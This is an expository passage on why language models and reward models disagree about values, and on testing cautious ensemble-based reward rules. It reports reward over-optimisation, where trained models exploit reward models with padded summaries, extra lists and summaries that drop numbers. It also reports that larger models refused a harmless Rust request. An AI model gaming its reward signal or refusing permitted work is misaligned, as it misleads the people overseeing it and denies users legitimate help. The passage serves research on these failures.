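Some apparent disagreements over values come from chance or from how researchers ask the question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four language models 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models chose among five verdicts, including that the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault. Pairs of models gave the same verdict 71% of the time on average, ranging from 63% to 77% depending on the pair.

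Asking the same model three times produced at least one different verdict on 4% to 13% of posts, averaging about 8%. Even if every unstable post led to a conflict, two models with the same usual verdicts would disagree on at most about 17% of posts, well below the 29% that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found. Random variation therefore can't explain all the disagreement.

The layout of the prompt had a larger effect. In a balanced sample with an unusually large share of ambiguous posts, about 23% of verdicts changed when the researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it. Changing the prompt could thus change a verdict almost as often as switching to another model.

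Yes-or-no questions can also exaggerate disagreement. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) covers ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which judged 18 dilemmas under many wordings. The models ranked the dilemmas in broadly the same order when they answered on a graded scale. Where a model departed from that order, it did so consistently across wordings, which suggests a real difference in its judgements. Yes-or-no versions produced much larger inconsistencies, so two models with similar graded judgements could look opposed.

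Models may also differ in whether they answer at all. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compares six models on 100 requests that involve conflicting values. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied fully with all of them and GPT-5 with 93, but Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 35 and asked a clarifying question on 60. Opus might rank the values much as the other models do but ask more often, so this is partly a difference in defaults.

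On less contested questions, current models agree closely. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority label of human annotators on 88% to 89% of ethical judgements, and that the leading models agreed with one another even more closely. But the models and the annotators often gave different moral grounds for the same label. If one judge condemns a lie because it hurts someone and another condemns it because it breaks a promise, they could disagree about a lie that breaks a promise and hurts nobody. Agreement on familiar cases may therefore hide differences that lead to conflict later.

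### What each explanation predicts

Underspecification is one of several possible causes of the remaining disagreements. These causes should produce different patterns of disagreement, although more than one can operate at once.

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Underspecification | Models that fit the same data equally well split, mainly on novel cases, until someone adds examples that separate them |
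| Different training data | Models from one company resemble each other more than they resemble other companies' models |
| Contradictory or vague instructions | Models trained to follow one document split where its rules conflict or leave room |
| Differences in ability | Weak models contradict themselves, and disagreement shrinks as models improve |
| Noisy labels | Disagreement has no stable direction, concentrates on close calls and shrinks with more labels |
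| Disagreement among raters | Models split where people split |
| No fact to find | Models and people can go on splitting however much data anyone collects |

The company patterns that Zhang and colleagues found are consistent with differences in training data. On requests that divided the twelve models, Claude models expressed "ethical responsibility" more often, and OpenAI models expressed efficiency more often. But models from the same company also disagreed. After removing similar requests, Zhang and colleagues had about 44,000 requests on which all twelve models diverged, 26,000 on which the OpenAI models did, and 21,000 on which the Claude models did. One model expressed some values, such as business effectiveness, up to 4.5 times as often as another, with no clear separation between companies.

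Christian and colleagues note that one developer trained two of the released reward models on the same preferences, yet the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama-based model to forms of "Freedom". Different preference data can't explain this conflict either. Christian and colleagues' controlled experiments, described earlier, also point to the base model.

The OpenAI comparison directly supports **contradictory or vague instructions** as a source of disagreement, though contradictions accounted for few of the cases. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge which of two responses each of 21 principles favoured, in two datasets of human preferences about safety. The principles conflicted on only 15% to 20% of pairs. On the rest, either the principles that favoured a response agreed, or none favoured either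 one. These were ordinary preference pairs, whereas Zhang and colleagues deliberately looked for conflicts, so instructions may clash much more often in hard cases.

Buyl and colleagues compare the people who label such pairs to judges. Unlike strict rules, principles require someone to decide how much weight each deserves in a given case. Two developers could adopt the same 21 principles and still train models that disagree, if their labellers weigh the principles differently.

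Differences in ability explain some of the disagreement, especially among small models. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) reports that a model's decision contradicted its own reasoning in about 32% of the checked responses from open-source models, compared with 3% to 5% for commercial ones. The models most prone to agree with whatever the question proposed were all small, and a single one of them could often prevent a unanimous verdict.

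The survey of ten reward models also suggests that models of similar ability rank words similarly, but it covers too few models for a regression to reliably separate ability from model family. Position on the RewardBench leaderboard predicted how similarly two models ranked words much better than base model, developer or size did. But position was closely tied to those other factors. The three highest-ranked models were all versions of Gemma with 27 billion parameters, the next six were all based on Llama, and the lowest was a small Gemma model.

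Differences in ability explain other observations less well. The difference between Llama and Gemma over "Freedom" and "Love", described earlier, seems to grow with model size. Zhang and colleagues also found a case in which larger models did worse. The larger models refused a user's request for code with "unsafe" types, a normal feature of the programming language Rust, while the smaller ones correctly identified the request as harmless.

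Noisy labels should matter less as datasets grow, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. Buyl and colleagues looked at pairs on which the principles were unanimous and found that human labels went against the principles on 28.9% of them in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. Reward models did so almost as often, on 21% to 23% and 13% to 18%. If the labels that opposed the principles were random mistakes, a well-trained reward model should have reproduced few of them. The people may instead have followed patterns that the 21 principles leave out, or the reward models may have made mistakes of their own. We can't tell which from the rates alone, and the rates also depend on how GPT-4o interpreted the principles.

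Conflicts between labellers also seem not to be mainly slips. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the conflicts in preference datasets by cause and traced most of them to factors such as unclear tasks or different tastes in style. Noise also doesn't easily explain leanings that keep the same direction when the wording changes, as in the study of 18 dilemmas.

### When people disagree too

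There is strong evidence that models tend to disagree where human raters do. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) reported that most of 28 language models followed common sense in clear moral cases and were uncertain in ambiguous ones. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that, across 1,618 real dilemmas, models match people closely when people largely agree. In the Reddit study, altering a post changed the verdict in 9% of tests when the original verdict was that only the other person was at fault, and in 54% when it was that no one was at fault.

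Disagreement among raters can produce disagreement among models in at least two ways. Different developers may hire different raters, so that each model learns a different majority view. Or the models may all learn from the same divided group. If 55% of its members prefer response A to response B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a lead of only 0.2 points, so a small difference between two reward models can reverse the ranking.

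That lead is the same whether everyone finds A very slightly better or 55% of people strongly favour A and 45% strongly oppose it. Choosing the wrong response does little harm when everyone is nearly indifferent, but when people are divided, either choice may be unacceptable to a large group even though the model's scores are nearly tied. The earlier suggestion that conflicts over near-ties tend to matter less therefore assumes that small gaps mean weak preferences, which can be false when raters are divided.

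These observations link disagreement to how contested a question is rather than how novel it is. A dispute over who should pay for a wedding is familiar but may still divide both people and models, and divided raters explain that disagreement. Models might also disagree about a novel case on which people all agree, because the training data omitted some feature of it. Underspecification, in the sense of a direction along which the training data did not vary, better explains this second kind of disagreement. Even predictors of checkable facts conflict on familiar data, so conflict among value models on a familiar question is not by itself evidence of a gap in the data.

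Released models therefore offer little direct evidence for underspecification. In 77% of cases, some OpenAI models complied with their document and others didn't. This is compatible with underspecification, since training may have left more than one way to apply the same rules, but the five models also differed in size and training, which could also explain the split. A better test would train several otherwise identical models with added examples that clarify a disputed rule, then measure whether they converge. In the experiment with the trading clerk, a few conflicting examples changed which goal a model followed.

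### Questions that may have no answer

Some questions of value may have no correct ranking. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva similarly consider correctness undefined for judgments of the Reddit posts, and Elle says that her survey questions have no correct answers. One possible reason is that reasonable people hold different values and none of them is mistaken. Another is that a single person's values can have gaps, as in the theories of incomplete preference described earlier. For example, someone may be unable to rank a life of freedom against a life of close relationships.

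Reward models can't represent such a gap, because any two scores either differ or tie. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that reward models can be good at telling good responses from bad ones and still be poor at recognising when two responses are equally good. If two models agreed wherever a correct ranking exists and ordered all other pairs at random, they would conflict on half of those other pairs. About 45% of all pairs would then need to have no correct order to produce the 22% conflict rate among the ten reward models. That share is high but not absurd, since the list compares things as unrelated as bike lanes and sliced bread.

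More data wouldn't end this kind of disagreement. If people divide evenly over a pair of responses, a larger sample only measures the division more precisely. Training could still make all the models agree, for example by using one company's policy as the label, but their agreement would reflect that policy rather than a fact about which response is better.

The main objection is that lasting disagreement doesn't prove there is no answer. People disagreed for centuries about slavery, and most now think one side was wrong. People may also disagree about a new question only because they have had little time to consider it, and better arguments or more experience could lead them to agree. Observing models can't settle this dispute, since models trained on human judgements would split in the same way whether or not there was a fact that people had missed.

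It helps designers to ask people about the cases on which the models disagree. If informed people readily agree, the models lacked information, and the new labels can supply it. If people remain split after discussion, or decline to rank the options, more labels of the same kind probably won't help. If a pair of options has no correct order, it is not a mistake for a unanimity rule to give no verdict, or for the default to be kept over the alternative. The rule's low coverage is a drawback only on pairs where one option really is better.

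## Tests of rules that rely on agreement among reward models

Researchers have tried making systems cautious wherever their value models disagree, first with simulated robots and then with language models. This caution kept the systems away from many bad options but also from some harmless ones, and it did not help when all the models made the same mistake.

### A robot that meets lava for the first time

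In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that crosses a grid map towards a target. Its designer, Alice, writes a reward function for maps of dirt and grass. The function favours short routes and penalises walking on grass. The robot then faces maps where 5% of the squares are lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that maximises the function as written may walk straight through it.

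The researchers' robot instead treats the written function as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes only that her function produces good behaviour on the maps she had in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote, $\tilde M$ the training map, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the routes that her function produces there, such as the number of steps on grass. The probability that her true weights are $w$ is then

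$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the probability before the robot sees her function, $\beta$ measures how good a designer she is, and $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every function she could have written. No training route touches lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero throughout the formula and stays exactly as uncertain as before. The lava weight plays the same role as $t$ in the three-feature example.

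The robot draws a set of weights from this distribution, finds each route's lowest score under those weights, and takes the route whose lowest score is highest. Some of the sampled weights penalize lava heavily, so the robot walks around it. It avoided lava reliably when it had a detector for each kind of terrain.

In another version, two sensors identify the terrain and always give matching readings in training. On the test maps, one sensor identifies some squares as the target while the other identifies them as grass. Reward functions based on either sensor fit the training maps equally well, so the cautious robot heads for a square that both sensors identify as the target. This works without determining which sensor is right, as long as one option is good according to both.

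The hardest versions had no lava detector. When the robot received 50 raw numbers for each square, it still avoided lava about as well as before. When it saw each square only through a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. A reward function that receives only that label can't penalise the square, so all the candidates share the error.

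### The price of avoiding the unfamiliar

A robot that avoids lava because it is new will also avoid a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. They expect that robots will need to ask their designers follow-up questions. Their main measure, the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, doesn't count missed opportunities, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect result.

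The cautious robot could still act because it could usually find a route over familiar ground. Whether it can do so depends on how much of the map is new. If lava squares are scattered at random over a very large grid, then according to percolation theory, a robot that moves in four directions can usually find a way across until about 41% of the squares are lava, and beyond that it usually can't. The test maps group similar squares together, so their threshold would differ. But the example shows that a cautious system's ability to act may drop suddenly, rather than steadily, as novelty increases.

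*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) applies a similar idea to a robot that learns from demonstrations. The demonstrations don't show how bad water is, so the method estimates how uncertain each terrain's reward is and steers the robot away from terrain with high uncertainty.

The result of worst-case planning also depends on where each reward function's zero point is set. Suppose that two sampled reward functions score one action at 3 and 5, and another at 4 and 1. The first action has the better worst case, 3 against 1. If scores are instead measured relative to the second action, the first action scores −1 and 4 and the second scores 0 and 0, so the second has the better worst case.

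An agent that fixes one option at zero in this way follows the unanimity rule with that option as the default. It keeps the default unless another option scores higher under every sampled function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. When the starting square is set to zero, the robot tries to stay where it is if it is very uncertain. Using the average features of the training routes worked best, and it makes the robot fall back on its training behavior. They attribute this result to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant that a route like the familiar ones was usually available.

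### Ensembles trained on another model's judgements

In language-model training, the main danger is over-optimisation, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the quality of the outputs starts to fall. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether an ensemble of five reward models prevents this. To have a known standard of quality, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of answers, and the smaller reward models learned from those labels. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in their random seeds. In one condition, they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

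"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compares three ways to combine the scores from several reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for variance. In best-of-$n$ selection, the lowest score and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation even with 12,500 answers to choose from, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

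Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two conservative rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

Training on the mean score moves the language model towards outputs on which the five reward models disagree, and the variance penalty largely prevents this, which may explain why caution helped. With noisy labels, training on the mean raised the variance of the reward models' scores about 2.5-fold, while training with the penalty raised it by only about 20%.

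However, the design leaves out some of the errors that matter most. The large reward model defines quality, so any bias it has counts as correct. If it favoured long answers, the experiment would record padding as an improvement. The labels were also flipped at random, which gave the five models no consistent wrong pattern to learn, though human labels may well contain such patterns.

### Ensembles trained on human judgements

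Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their tasks and got less favourable results. They combined reward models in groups of five, and the models in each group differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed. A larger T5 reward model then compared each selected output with an ordinary output from the same language model. The table shows how often the selected output won when the reward models had 3 billion parameters.

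| Rule | Summaries, fine-tuning seeds | Summaries, pretraining seeds | Helpfulness, fine-tuning seeds | Helpfulness, pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

Summaries that a single reward model chose from 64 candidates won 85.3% of the time, and helpfulness responses chosen from 32 won 77.9%. On summaries, averaging over fine-tuning seeds added 2.0 points, while averaging over pretraining seeds, which gives a more varied ensemble of the same size, added 4.7. Ensembles also beat single models on both tasks when judged by PaLM 2, which had not seen the preference data.

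The minimum was at or near the bottom of every column, though it still beat a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues describe it as generally inferior to the other rules. With the smallest reward models, the conservative rules did slightly better than the mean on summaries, perhaps because those models' scores varied more. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* suggests that the minimum does poorly in small or correlated ensembles because it uses only the lowest score.

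Taking the minimum also requires scores that are comparable across models. Suppose model A scores two responses at 3 and 1, while model B scores them at −10 and −9. The responses' lowest scores are −10 and −9, so the second response wins. Adding 15 to both of B's scores gives 5 and 6. This changes none of B's preferences, but the lowest scores are now 3 and 1, and the first response wins. Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine the constant added to a model's scores, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

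Reinforcement learning again caused more problems than selection. The next table shows the average score the larger T5 model gave to summaries from language models trained against the smallest reward models. A lower penalty lets the language model move further from its starting point.

| Penalty for moving away | Single model | Mean over fine-tuning seeds | Mean over pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
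| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

The three methods do equally well under a strong penalty. As the penalty weakens, quality first improves and then drops. The ensemble with different pretraining seeds improves for longer and its quality drops less, but it still over-optimises, though by this judge's scores only with the smallest reward models.

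Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles are less effective than the experiment with synthetic labels suggested. A likely explanation is that models trained on human preferences share more of their mistakes. Selection pressure doesn't explain the difference. A standard measure of how far best-of-$n$ selection shifts a model's outputs, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, is 3.2 for 64 outputs and 8.4 for the 12,500 that Coste and colleagues used.

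### Staying close to the start where models disagree

Instead of lowering the scores of disputed outputs, a developer can limit how much training changes the language model's behaviour on them. Banerjee and colleagues did this with the ten reward heads described earlier. Ordinary training penalises every departure from the starting model at the same rate. Their method multiplies the penalty by the variance of the heads' scores, $\sigma^2$, so the best policy for an average score $\hat R$ has the form

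$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat R(x,y)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. With $\beta = 1$ and an average score of 2, training multiplies a response's relative weight by about 7.4 if the variance is 1, but only by about 1.6 if it is 4. The starting model acts as a default, and strong disagreement keeps the system near it without blocking all change.

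The team trained GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with each method. With ordinary training, 29% of the runs ended up worse than the starting model, compared with 5% of the runs with the new method. Average quality was about the same for both methods. But the heads often disagree by enough to make $\sigma^2$ larger than 1, so the new penalty may also have been stronger overall. A comparison with a uniformly stronger penalty would show how much of the benefit came from tracking disagreement.

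The theory behind the method assumes that the reward models' estimates centre on the true reward, which rules out a shared error. In further tests, language models gave a range of possible scores for each text, and the team defined the midpoint of that range as the true reward. This definition guarantees the assumption, so the tests can't show what happens when every model is wrong in the same direction.

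### Bad answers that every member approves

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing what the language models wrote before and after reinforcement learning. Their reward models had 770 million parameters, and their ensemble averaged the scores of reward models pretrained with different seeds.

In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of replies contained them, and the share was similar after training against three of the five members individually. On the Reddit task, training against the ensemble doubled the length of both the summaries and the longest sequence they copied from the post. Training for factual consistency made summaries shorter and led them to omit numbers, which is an easy way to avoid getting them wrong. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, the ensemble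 couldn't prevent these changes because all its members scored them as improvements.

They attribute this to where ensembles tend to show uncertainty. Retrained models often disagree about near-ties, but far from the training data they may all extend a learned pattern in the same direction, and their agreement makes them look certain.

A simple example shows how this defeats cautious rules. Suppose that five reward models add 0.3, 0.35, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5 points for every extra sentence. Ten extra sentences gain between 3 and 5 points, and twenty gain between 6 and 10. The models increasingly disagree about the size of the gain, but they all give the longer text a higher score. The lowest score rises by 0.3 points per sentence without limit, so neither the worst-case rule nor the unanimity rule ever stops the growth. A penalty of half the variance would stop it, but only after 80 extra sentences.

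The summaries and the lists probably went wrong for different reasons. People preferred slightly longer summaries, so the labels gave the reward models some reason to favour length. Reinforcement learning then exaggerated a small preference far beyond the range of the data. But lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected replies, so the labels gave little obvious reason to favour them. A reward model that was indifferent to lists might have fitted the data just as well. If so, the Rashomon set contained models that would have objected, and the ensemble contained none. (Equal overall rates don't prove this, because lists could still have predicted preferences for particular kinds of question.)

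### Stronger models with the same dislike of hedging

Newer reward models also share mistakes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five released reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three were Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which share a training procedure but have different base models, and one of these led the *RewardBench 2* ranking. The fourth came from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa. The first four were close to the best available.

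In one test, the researchers added an expression of doubt to an answer, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a good reward model should prefer a wrong answer that is hedged, because it is less harmful if it admits doubt. All five models significantly preferred the unhedged version. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

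This preference appears across several base models and at least three developers, so mixing models from different sources would not have removed it. A unanimity rule over these five models would tend to approve falsely confident replies. It could also give more verdicts than it should. If a system's default is to say it is unsure and ask a person, and its reward models score such replies too low, more alternatives will beat the default under every model.

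The models differed more on length. Fein and colleagues paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct answers that were either short or padded to about 477 words. The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models chose it less often, and sometimes rejected a correct answer because it was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. An ensemble of old and new models would tend to disagree about padding, so the unanimity rule would often give no verdict. In an ensemble of only newer models, the overcorrection could be another shared error.

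### What agreement in a sample can establish

An ensemble is a small sample of the Rashomon set. If five independently trained models all approve an option, up to 45% of the models from the same training procedure could still reject it, by the usual 95% standard. At that rejection rate, five randomly drawn models would all approve the option about one time in twenty ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). With ten models, the upper bound falls to 26%. These bounds cover only the models that the procedure would return, not the rest of the Rashomon set.

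Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of four and five reward models performed about equally well in most cases. Adding another model of the same kind therefore helps little, perhaps because it makes the same mistakes as the others.

The correction that Fein and colleagues propose for hedging helps to show what such a sample can miss. They record a reward model's internal representation of answers with and without the expression of doubt. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$. They then remove that direction from every new representation $h$ before the model calculates a score. If the last step is a linear layer with weights $w$, the new score is

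$$w^\top\!\left(h - (p^\top h)\,p\right) = \left(w - (w^\top p)\,p\right)^{\!\top} h$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary reward model of the same design, with different weights in its last layer. The correction reduced the bias against hedging in all five models, and the paper reports no significant loss of accuracy on *RewardBench 2*. So a model with a linear last layer has a counterpart in the same class that scores about as well on a standard benchmark but often reverses the original model's judgments of hedged answers. Whether both belong to one Rashomon set depends on how well they fit the original preferences, which a benchmark measures only indirectly.

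Correcting a model in this way requires someone to suspect the bias first, and it works only for simple biases. Fein and colleagues could reduce biases involving length, hedging and the order of answers, but not a tendency to agree with the user or a preference for particular models' writing styles.

The lava robot had the same sampling problem, since it compared only a limited set of reward functions. It did better when it took the worst case for each step separately than for the whole route at once. Suppose each of three unfamiliar terrains is harmful under half of the possible functions, independently of the others. With five sampled functions, the chance that every terrain is harmful under at least one of them is about 91%. The chance that all three are harmful under the same sampled function is only about 49%. Judging each step separately therefore takes fewer sampled functions to detect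 the dangers. But a system that judges parts separately can also reject a good combination, as the earlier example of $(3,1,1)$ and $(3,1,-1)$ showed.

### Estimating uncertainty around one model

Training a large ensemble takes a lot of compute, so some recent methods estimate uncertainty in other ways. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* reviews several of them. Yang and colleagues (2026) treat the weights of a reward model's last layer as uncertain. The variance of a response's score is then $h^\top \Sigma h$, where $h$ is the response's representation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights after training. This variance is large when $h$ points in a direction that the training data barely covered. In the three-feature example, if the standard deviation of $t$ were 5, the score of $(3,1,k)$ would have a standard deviation of $5|k|$. The estimate grows with distance from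 the data even if several retrained models would happen to agree.

However, it can only detect novelty that the network's internal representation captures. It also offers little protection against a bias that the labels support, because more data then makes the model more confident in the wrong weight.

Sun and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to output a distribution of scores instead of a single number, and Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune one to give pessimistic scores. Both approaches need training data that include information about uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* points out that ordinary training treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same choice. It recommends keeping the annotators' confidence and training with a measure such as the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. The paper is theoretical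 and does not test this advice.

These methods describe uncertainty around one trained model. To find a different model that fits equally well, researchers need something closer to ACE or DivDis, which train models to fit the same labelled data but disagree on unlabelled cases. For reward models, they could collect unusual outputs, such as replies made almost entirely of lists, and train candidate models to rank them differently while still matching the human preferences. If the candidates could do both, the preference data would not be enough to determine whether lists are good, and a person could label a few of the disputed pairs.

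### How often would a strict rule give a verdict?

None of these experiments was designed to measure how often every candidate prefers an option to a fixed default, or how that rate changes as options become more novel or more important. The lava experiment counted entries into lava, and the language-model experiments measured output quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues report the closest figures. When reward models with 3 billion parameters and different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 64 summaries, two of them chose the same one 26% of the time, compared with under 2% by chance. A rule that acted only when all five models made the same choice would act at most 26% of the time. But the unanimity rule can act if all five prefer the same summary to the default, even if each has a different favourite. If the default is an average summary, this would probably happen much more often,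 because the models usually score one another's choices well above average.

As reinforcement learning went on, the reward models ranked outputs less similarly, which suggests that the rule's coverage fell. But they also kept rewarding longer summaries and more lists, so the rule could still produce verdicts in the cases where its precision was falling.

Researchers could measure both coverage and precision with existing tools. They would keep five reward models fixed, save copies of a language model at intervals during training, and compare each copy's outputs with those of the starting model. The share of comparisons on which all five agree is the coverage at each stage, and people's judgements on a sample of those comparisons would give the precision. To see how coverage changes with importance, researchers would need tasks in which some errors matter far more than others, and summarizing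 Reddit posts isn't such a task. Eisenstein and colleagues have released all 15 of their pretrained T5 models, so others could run such a test without repeating the pretraining, which is the most expensive step.
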